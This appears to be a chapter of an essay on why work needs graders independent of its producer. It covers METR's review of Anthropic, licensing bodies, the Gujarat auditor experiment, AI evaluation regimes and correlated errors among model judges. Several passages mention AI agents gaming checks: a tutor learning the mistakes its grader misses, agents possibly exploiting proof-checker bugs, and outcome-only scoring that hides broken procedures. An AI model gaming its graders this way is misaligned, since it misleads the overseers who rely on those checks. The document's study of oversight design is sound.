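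The New York teachers' marks also bunched at a cut-off, but that pattern was visible across 1.6 million exam papers and can't be seen in a single report. The public sentence was probably true as Anthropic understood it, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was, and the public had no way to notice. METR's review came out almost three months later, on 5 November. Five days after that, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

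### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published a second document on the same day. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures for computing power and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

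The figures below compare Anthropic's recent rate of progress with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. They are based mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
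| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but much less sure how much was due to AI and how much to other causes, such as hiring.

Staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them need not mean that staff exaggerated sixfold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, gives a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays on its old path, making research 2 to 3 times as productive requires 4 to 9 times as much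 labour (the square of the gain), and somewhat more as the easy ideas run out. The polls could therefore be roughly right, but METR still treated them as very loose evidence because nobody had checked the answers against finished work.

METR controlled its methods and its conclusions, so Anthropic's staff could not pick the most convenient analysis. But METR reanalysed Anthropic's measurements instead of taking its own, so its assessment was closer to a second opinion on the same records than to a second test like the Chicago retests. Any fault in Anthropic's index, such as benchmarks that newer models had nearly maxed out, would also affect METR's analysis.

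Readers outside both organisations see less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR could state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up.

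That is a serious reason to redact, since publishing a recipe for faster progress would worsen the risk METR was studying. Redacting is also commercially convenient, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted text each motive accounts for. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter to give it the full report. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work hard for others to verify.

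Outside reviews don't always lose this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. The rate of progress, though, is probably a more valuable secret than the information METR needed for that study.

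A right to stop publication can do more damage than a right to redact, even if nobody uses it, because a redaction at least leaves a visible gap. Anthropic had the right to stop publication of a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It approved the review without redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reader who sees only approved reviews, like a doctor who sees only published trials, can't tell what is missing.

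### Does only the developer know enough?

Developers can object that nobody else has the access or expertise to evaluate their products well, and they are largely right about access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An unbiased independent evaluator without inside data might well have reached the wrong conclusion.

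Developers can, however, give outside evaluators access. A surgeon knows the operation best, but a blinded assessor can still examine the patient afterwards. METR needed about 27 weeks of one person's work to form a view of Anthropic's progress, which is a small amount of work for a company of that size. Anthropic no longer defends the strong form of the objection. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access like that of employees, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand.

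The claim about expertise is weaker. Anthropic knew far more than METR about how its staff use Claude, yet METR found the miscounted answer. METR also knew from its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Building a model and measuring its effects take different skills, and a developer may be better at the first. The developer does have to explain its records and correct misunderstandings, which is why METR interviewed so many Anthropic researchers, but it can do that without deciding the conclusion.

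A harder problem is that people with enough expertise tend to be close to the companies. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published two months before METR's November reports, argues unequivocally that METR is not. It says that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, including some ties that METR had itself disclosed, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

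METR's criticisms of both Risk Reports are good evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but they don't address the point about authority. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

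## Independent examining and licensing bodies

METR could study Anthropic's records only on terms that Anthropic accepted, but an American medical school has no such control over the examination its students must pass to become doctors. The fourth premise holds that measurement outside the producer's control exposes or prevents inflated scores at acceptable cost. Medicine, law and aviation have each used some form of outside measurement, and a few places have gone without it, which allows some comparisons.

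### How an American doctor gets a licence

Medical schools teach students, grade their coursework and award the MD degree. A separate nonprofit, the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), writes and scores the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which it runs jointly with the Federation of State Medical Boards. Students usually take Step 1, on the science behind medicine, after their second year, and Step 2, on patient care, before they graduate. They take Step 3 during residency, their years of supervised hospital work. A medical board in each state then checks the applicant's degree, examination results, training and past conduct, and decides whether to license the doctor. It can suspend or revoke the licence later.

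A school can therefore graduate a weak student but can't license one. Many of the examination's question writers teach at medical schools, but they can't choose the questions after seeing what their own students have learnt, and they don't mark their own students' answers.

For much of the nineteenth century, a diploma was often the only qualification an American doctor had. Many states had repealed their licensing laws, and many schools were small businesses whose lecturers lived on students' fees and also decided who graduated. A school that failed many students would have lost income. From the 1870s, states set up boards that inspected schools' diplomas and later examined the applicants themselves. Reformers founded the National Board of Medical Examiners in 1915, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination replaced two older national examinations in 1992. Medical schools also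 improved greatly over this period for many other reasons, so the history can't show how much outside examination contributed.

### Do higher scores mean better doctors?

*The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* compares doctors' exam scores with how their patients fared. It covers 196,881 hospital stays under 1,765 doctors in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019, for heart failure, heart attack, stroke, pneumonia and chronic lung disease. Patients whose doctors had scored higher were less likely to die in hospital and went home sooner. The odds of death were about 5.5% lower for each standard deviation in the doctor's score. If 50 in every 1,000 patients died under a doctor with an average score, between two and three fewer would die under a doctor who scored one standard deviation higher.

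*Assessment Briefs* presented the result as further support for the examination's validity. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critical commentary on medical research, criticized the paper at length and pointed out that its authors came from the NBME, so the maker of the examination had evaluated its own examination. The study was also observational. High scorers may get jobs in better hospitals, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers have measured.

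In a *JAMA* study reported by Medical Xpress (2024), Gray and colleagues compared doctors' scores on an outside examination with grades from their own teachers. The doctors had recently finished training in internal medicine. Each had a score from the specialty's certification examination, which is separate from the licence, and "milestone" ratings from the residency programme that had trained them. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores were about 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The milestone ratings did not predict patients' outcomes.

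This fits the fourth premise, with two complications. Gray works for the board that sets the examination. The two grades also differ in content, because the examination tests medical knowledge and the ratings also cover matters such as professionalism. Teachers might have predicted outcomes just as well if they had marked a knowledge test fairly. The researchers still consider the ratings valuable to people running training programmes, who can use them to find out where a trainee needs more work.

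### Wisconsin's lawyers

Wisconsin lets graduates of its two law schools, at the University of Wisconsin and Marquette University, practise law there without taking the bar examination. This exemption, called diploma privilege, was once common in other states. According to the Wisconsin Board of Bar Examiners, the school certifies the graduate's legal competence, and the board certifies the graduate's character and fitness. Lawyers who trained elsewhere must take the examination or prove that they have practised.

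Wisconsin's law schools certify their own graduates, but clients there don't seem to complain more than clients elsewhere, as they should if the schools let through many bad lawyers. *ABA Disciplinary Study Throws Water On 'Bar Exam Protects The Public' Argument* (2020), a commentary by Above the Law, a legal news site critical of the bar examination, cites a 2018 American Bar Association survey in which Wisconsin's complaint rate was between 5% and 10%, as in most states. Arizona and Nevada, which require the examination, had rates of about 16%. Disciplinary authorities also charge lawyers with misconduct less often in Wisconsin than in most other states. Within Wisconsin, where all lawyers face the same disciplinary system, those admitted by diploma are about as likely to receive public discipline as those admitted by examination.

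These comparisons are too imprecise to detect a modest effect. Suppose that 5% of a state's lawyers would never have passed an examination, and that clients complain about them at a rate of 16%, twice the usual 8%. The state's overall rate would rise to only 8.4%, and rates vary between states by far more than that for other reasons. Complaints are also a poor measure of the competence that the examination tests. Above the Law suggests, probably correctly, that greed and poor work habits matter more to complaints than forgotten legal doctrine does. A client who loses a case because the lawyer didn't know the law may never learn the reason. A few studies do suggest that lawyers who struggled with the bar examination are more likely to commit misconduct later, but that could be true even if requiring the examination hardly changes the total amount of misconduct.

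Wisconsin's schools also have limited freedom to certify their own graduates. The state's supreme court prescribes much of what their students must study, the privilege covers only two schools, and graduates usually have to pass an outside examination to work in another state. On this evidence, self-certification by a few closely regulated schools does no measurable harm. This counts against the view that an outside examination is always worth requiring, but it is weak evidence about schools that can lose money by failing students, as the old medical schools could.

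### When the teacher may also be the examiner

Few rules forbid teachers to examine altogether. Most allow it on conditions, and two written rules show how exact the conditions can be.

ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for organisations that certify people, in occupations from welding to information security. Its third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), was published in March. The final draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), describes teaching and certifying within one organisation, or within two related ones, as "a threat to impartiality". In an extract from ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2012 edition applied that phrase only to teaching and certifying within a single legal entity, so an organisation could have avoided the wording by moving its courses into a sister company. Under the draft, two bodies can be related through common owners, directors,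 staff or contracts if these give one body a stake in the other's decisions or a way to influence them.

An organisation that does both may continue, but the draft requires it to

- document the threats to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them;
- show that its certification work is independent of its teaching;
- avoid giving the impression that taking its course helps an applicant;
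- accept equivalent courses from elsewhere, if it requires a course at all;
- keep staff from examining or supervising candidates they have trained, unless it can show how it controls the conflict of interest.

As worded, the last condition bars people from examining their own trainees but would not stop an AI tutor from doing so, because the draft defines staff as individuals. A separate clause on AI requires the organisation to check the system's results with human experts, keep the system under human oversight and show that its use is valid, reliable and fair. Those measures would detect bad marking, but the clause does not require the organisation to use different software for teaching and marking.

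The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets private examiners give the practical tests for pilot certificates. Its *Designee Management Policy* (2025) bars them from teaching during a test. Examiners may usually test an applicant they have trained only if another instructor recommends the applicant and has given them at least three hours of flight instruction in preparation for the test within the previous two calendar months. Teachers can therefore still grade their own pupils, but a second instructor must also judge the pupil ready. There are exceptions for some advanced certificates, with the FAA's permission, and for rare aeroplanes that hardly anyone else is qualified to teach.

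Pupils pay these examiners, and an examiner known to be lenient might expect more business. The FAA therefore watches for examiners who almost never fail anyone, whose tests are unusually short, or whose applicants travel long distances to reach them. Its inspectors observe a new examiner's first test, may attend later ones unannounced, and interview recently tested pilots.

A flying school can earn the right to examine its own graduates. Under the eCFR's *Examining Authority*, the school must have put forward at least ten students from the course in the previous two years, and 90% of them must have passed at the first attempt with an FAA inspector or an examiner the school doesn't employ. Its graduates can then get their certificates without taking the FAA's tests, but the school's own tests need FAA approval and must be at least as broad and difficult.

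The idea is sensible because it lets the school grade itself only after outsiders have confirmed its standards, but it requires little evidence. If each student had a 70% chance of passing, a school with ten students would have a 15% chance of at least nine passing. At 80%, the chance would be 38%. The school also chooses which students to put forward. The listed conditions for renewing the privilege do not include new outside results, so a school that has grown lenient could still qualify.

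### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Nobody assigned schools or states to different systems at random in these professions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized experiment on factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around its two largest cities.

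Since 1996, Gujarat had required such plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The auditors worked for separate firms and needed suitable degrees. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose the right to audit. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the measurements properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

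The researchers left about half the plants under this system and changed four things for the rest.

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen.
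- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors there. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. This bunching just under the limit resembles the bunching of New York examination papers at the pass mark, except that here the researchers had an independent measurement of the same chimneys.

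The table covers all eight pollutants.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Overstatement | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that should have failed (this share is *f* in the formula for self-graded quizzes). Under the reformed system, they passed at least 14%. Misreporting almost vanished on average for air pollution but fell by only about three-fifths for water, and auditors under the reformed system still reported too many dust readings just under the limit.

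Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and that the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cut pollution because they realised the regulator would now get accurate figures. This is the most important result for the fourth premise, because few studies of better measurement also test whether the outcome itself improved.

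The experiment took place in one state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its results may not apply to other industries or countries. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, though the share was similar in both groups.

### Five parts of independence

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors were independent in the everyday sense, since they worked for someone else and had no factory of their own, but this did very little good. "Independent" covers at least five separate things: who appoints the grader, who pays, what the grader can access, whether anyone checks the grader, and whether a bad grade has consequences.

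The experiment changed appointment, pay and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. If only the fee had risen, plants could still have offered auditors side payments. With only repeated measurements, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. And if auditors had only been assigned at random, at the old price, they could not have afforded to do the work. Duflo and colleagues also have some evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped by itself, but this part was not randomised.

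In New York, which had already banned re-scoring, appointing markers from other schools worked without any change in their pay. The difference from Gujarat probably lies in why the graders were lenient, so it helps to know what a grader stands to gain before choosing a remedy. New York's teachers wanted to help pupils they knew, so giving the papers to strangers was enough. Gujarat's auditors wanted to be hired again, and a new auditor who depends on the client for the next job has the same reason to please.

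Access matters partly because of who controls the timing. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, while the colleges came unannounced. The FAA's inspectors can also arrive unannounced to check pilot examiners, and a medical board doesn't need a school's permission to examine its students.

Accurate grades mattered in Gujarat largely because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants reduced their pollution most. The auditors could not close a plant themselves and only had to report to a regulator that could, much as the NBME scores an examination and leaves licensing to the state.

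### Objections to licensing

The best-known objection is capture, in which a body meant to protect the public comes to serve the people it oversees. Doctors hold most of the seats on state medical boards. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court refused to exempt it from antitrust law. The board was independent of the dental schools, but not of dentists. Wisconsin's Board of Bar Examiners spreads its eleven seats more widely, with five for lawyers, three for judges and law teachers, and three for members of the public.

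An examination can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to skill. American bar associations turned against diploma privilege as the profession began to diversify, and some states abolished it specifically to stop Black law graduates from practising. The examination that replaced it was useful for excluding these graduates because it was independent of the law schools. Somebody therefore needs to check whom an examining body fails as well as whom it passes.

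Outside examining costs money. Gujarat's reformed audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, not counting the repeat measurements, though most of the old reports were worthless. The USMLE once included a test in which students examined actors playing patients. Almost all American students passed, and Lehman and Guercio calculated in 2013 that the test cost about $1.1 million for each one who failed it twice. The NBME and the state boards' federation dropped the test in 2021 and now leave the assessment of hands-on skills largely to the schools and hospitals that teach them.

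An independent examination can encourage narrow preparation, as state school tests have. Hospitals used to pick residents partly by their scores on Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, although its purpose was only to show who was fit for a licence. Students responded by spending months on practice questions, often at the expense of their courses. Since 2022, Step 1 has reported only a pass or a fail. Assessment Briefs notes that there are no plans to reverse this, or to stop giving numerical scores for the later steps, so some of the pressure has presumably moved to Step 2.

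### Who evaluates AI companies' models?

Outside evaluation of AI is much younger than any of these systems, and its main forms in late 2026 have different parts missing.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access to the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer has promised it | The European Commission |
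| US testing framework | The government | The government | Voluntary | The government, at least in practice |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government | Voluntary | Only the developer |
| METR's study of Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR, apart from free use of the models | Anthropic could refuse requests | Only Anthropic |
| Licensed private verifiers (proposed) | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | A condition of the scheme | Depends on the law |

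The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They also promise not to store or study the evaluators' test questions without permission, which helps keep the questions secret. Under the Act, the European Commission can test a model, appoint its own experts, and restrict or withdraw the model.

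This arrangement looks much like Gujarat's before the experiment. The regulator has strong powers, but the routine evidence comes from evaluators chosen by the regulated company. The Commission's right to run its own tests could serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But auditors there knew that one reading in five would be repeated, and the Commission has not announced what share of evaluations it will repeat.

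The American arrangement has nearly the opposite weakness. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which the government could test leading models for up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice. The government chooses its own testers and can evidently refuse a release, so a developer can't pick a lenient examiner. But The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about the framework. Medical students can read what their examination covers, but without a published standard for AI models, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal is due to danger, politics or a faulty test.

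Government institutes such as the UK's do not rely on developers for business, and the UK institute has published results that embarrassed every company it tested. However, it still depends on those companies for early access, and it is part of a government that would like them to invest in the country. Private evaluators can be just as frank, as METR was in its reviews of Anthropic, but they also need the developer's permission to do their work.

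Some people want governments to license private verifiers, combining private expertise with public authority. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators licensed and supervised by the government. They argue that these regulators could keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. Anthropic would be one of the companies buying this oversight. In California, the nonprofit Fathom supported a 2025 bill, SB 813, whose early version would have given developers some protection in court if an approved private body had certified their models.

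The argument about expertise is sound, since governments do struggle to hire people who understand these systems. But a developer that gets the same legal protection from any verifier on the list will tend to prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed. Gujarat had also had the power, on paper, to strike off dishonest auditors for more than ten years before the experiment, which still found auditors passing most of the bad readings. There is much better evidence for a licensing law that assigns verifiers to companies, pays them from a common levy and has someone else repeat a known share of their tests.

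An independent body that examines AI systems would still need to establish that its tests measure the right thing. Bodies that examine doctors can compare exam scores with outcomes for nearly 200,000 patients, and even that evidence is open to dispute. There may never be enough cases of the rare disasters that most worry AI regulators to make the same comparison.

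## Choosing a separation for an AI system, and when self-checking is enough

Unlike rare disasters, most of the work that AI systems do is routine and common enough that we can measure how often a grader is right. Applying the fourth premise, that outside measurement exposes or prevents inflated scores at acceptable cost, then means choosing what should check a given system's work.

Suppose the AI tutor writes 1,000 worked solutions for its pupils, and 200 of them are wrong. A grader checks each one before the pupils see it. A grader that misses 10% of the wrong solutions lets 20 through, or 2% of the total. One that shares the tutor's blind spots and misses 60% lets 120 through, or 12%. The second grader might do just as well as the first on other authors' solutions, because it mainly misses mistakes it would have made itself.

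Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a grader's usefulness by what they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If neither grader rejects any correct solutions, the first accepts 820, of which 97.6% are correct, and the second accepts 920, of which 87.0% are correct. These are gains of 17.6 and 7.0 percentage points over the original 80%. In tests of 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of related models, and usually largest when it checked those of unrelated models. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from related models.

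Bias may explain the small gains from self-checking, but some models may also have caught many of their mistakes before the formal check began. One newer family of models already wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

### Six separations compared

The table lists the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order isn't fixed, since a good model can catch more errors than carelessly written tests.

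| Separation | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh conversation | Leniency towards work in its own earlier reply | Mistakes the model can't recognise | A little computation |
| Another model from the same developer | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Preference for the family, and shared training | Running a second model |
| A model from another developer | Preference for the family | Mistakes common to leading models | Running it, and sending it the work |
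| Fixed tests outside the agent's reach | Leniency, and changes to the tests | Anything the tests omit | Writing and renewing the tests |
| People regrading a random sample | Many mistakes that models share | Rare faults, and people's own mistakes | Expert time |
| Measuring the real-world result | The gap between the test and the goal | Harm already done, and rules broken on the way | Delay, and often a comparison group |

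Starting a fresh conversation takes so little effort that there is rarely a reason not to do it. Doing so removed most of the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found in code reviews. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also reports that models often leave errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors appear to come from someone else. In those cases the model has the knowledge to find the mistake, but a fresh conversation can't help when that knowledge is missing.

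Replacing one model grader with another can change the scores even if the answers stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. A school that switched graders in January couldn't tell from the scores whether its tutor had improved since December, unless both graders marked some of the same work.

Fixed tests score work the same way whoever did it, and measuring the real-world result avoids relying on a test. But an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of simulated retail tasks when only the outcome counted, and on 58% when it also had to follow the required procedure. Real results can also arrive too late. The school has to wait a year to learn whether the tutor's pupils can still use fractions by then, and it has to find similar pupils who didn't use the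 tutor for comparison.

People are the usual but imperfect standard for grading open-ended work. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on business decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess the answers. It also acknowledges that a second group of experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained people rate each answer, all three agreed 81% of the time. People may also approve a model's grades without really checking them, which *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls rubber-stamping. Having people grade the work before they see the model's grades should reduce this risk.

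### How many mistakes do models share?

Using a model from another developer is the most popular separation, and its value depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

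Shared mistakes also affect grades. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B correct on 67%, although the small Qwen model scored lower than Llama, 41% to 51%, on a multiple-choice version of the questions with an answer key. Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

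This pattern has continued in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. To express how much evidence a panel of *n* judges provides when their errors have an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues use

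effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

For these three judges, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4.

The same correlation would greatly reduce the value of a second grader to the school. If each grader misses a share *f* of the wrong solutions, the share that both miss is

*f*² + ρ × *f* × (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.1 and no correlation, both graders miss 1% of the 200 wrong solutions, so the second grader cuts the number that get through from 20 to 2. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 6%, and 12 get through.

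Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as three models from Google did, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from using unrelated models, but they measured whether a grader catches a particular author's mistakes, while Hossain and colleagues measured whether two graders fail on the same items. Lu and colleagues' models were also older and varied more in ability. A model from another developer is still a sensible choice of grader, if only because it avoids bias towards models from the same family, but knowing who developed it isn't enough to tell how independent it is.

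Using a judge with a different design does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge, and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases.

Weaker models can make a panel of judges more independent, because their errors correlated only weakly (0.07) with those of the leading models. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But judges also need to be accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%).

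Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. The school could have teachers mark 100 of the tutor's solutions and compare which wrong ones each candidate grader misses. The school would need to repeat the test if the tutor later trained on the grader's verdicts, because training can teach the tutor to make the mistakes that the grader misses. Decoupled approval would not prevent this, since it protects feedback from tampering but not from the grader's own errors.

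### Self-checking while the work is in progress

A self-check does much less harm when it only prompts a revision and something else decides whether the work is good enough. Its value then depends on two numbers:

change in accuracy = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured both by asking five models to review their own answers without outside help. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 as percentages of all questions.

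| Task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with easily checked answers | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Expert-level multiple-choice questions | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |

In the logic puzzles, a model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a list of conditions. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. On average across the five models, review removed about two-thirds of the errors on these puzzles, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. The expert questions had no such check, and Haiku's changes there and in multiple-choice reasoning were too small to distinguish from chance. Even the strongest model in the study, a version of Gemini Pro, spoiled 9.3% of its answers to the expert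 questions while correcting 10.6%.

Haiku also got worse at Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, apparently treating a request for review as a request for change. A developer who sees an agent revise almost everything should therefore suspect that the instructions are causing the changes before concluding that the agent is diligent. The study didn't cover programming or long pieces of writing, where agents do much of their work.

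*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that models corrected themselves more reliably when they could consult outside resources than when they relied on themselves. A coding agent can get outside information by running tests. It can use these tests freely if the developer withholds separate ones for the final grade.

A model judge can be useful inside a system for the same reason. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that reordering search results by a model's judgements improved them, and that people who assessed the results afterwards agreed. The problem arose when the same model also graded the finished system, because the system had already selected the results that model rated highly.

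A self-check can be enough when the requirements are explicit and a missed error is easy to correct. An AI tutor can check that a worksheet has ten questions and that each answer satisfies its equation. If it misses something, a pupil will probably notice and the tutor can correct it the same day. But the tutor doesn't have the evidence to check whether the worksheet taught anyone fractions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

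The strongest exception to the case against self-grading is in mathematics. People and AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects invalid proofs regardless of how many a model submits or how highly it rates them.

In November 2026 this allowed mathematicians to accept a proof that nobody had read in full. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

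A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They took the statement of the theorem from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, rather than from Alpöge. Two independent tools confirmed that the new code proved exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then verified an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Anthropic's employee and model had produced the work, but neither controlled the statement or the checking.

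The communities used several checkers because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, which led people to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. Several checkers, like several model judges, protect against a flaw only if they don't all share it. Two of the checkers for the Riemann proof, including one by Breitner, therefore come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics.

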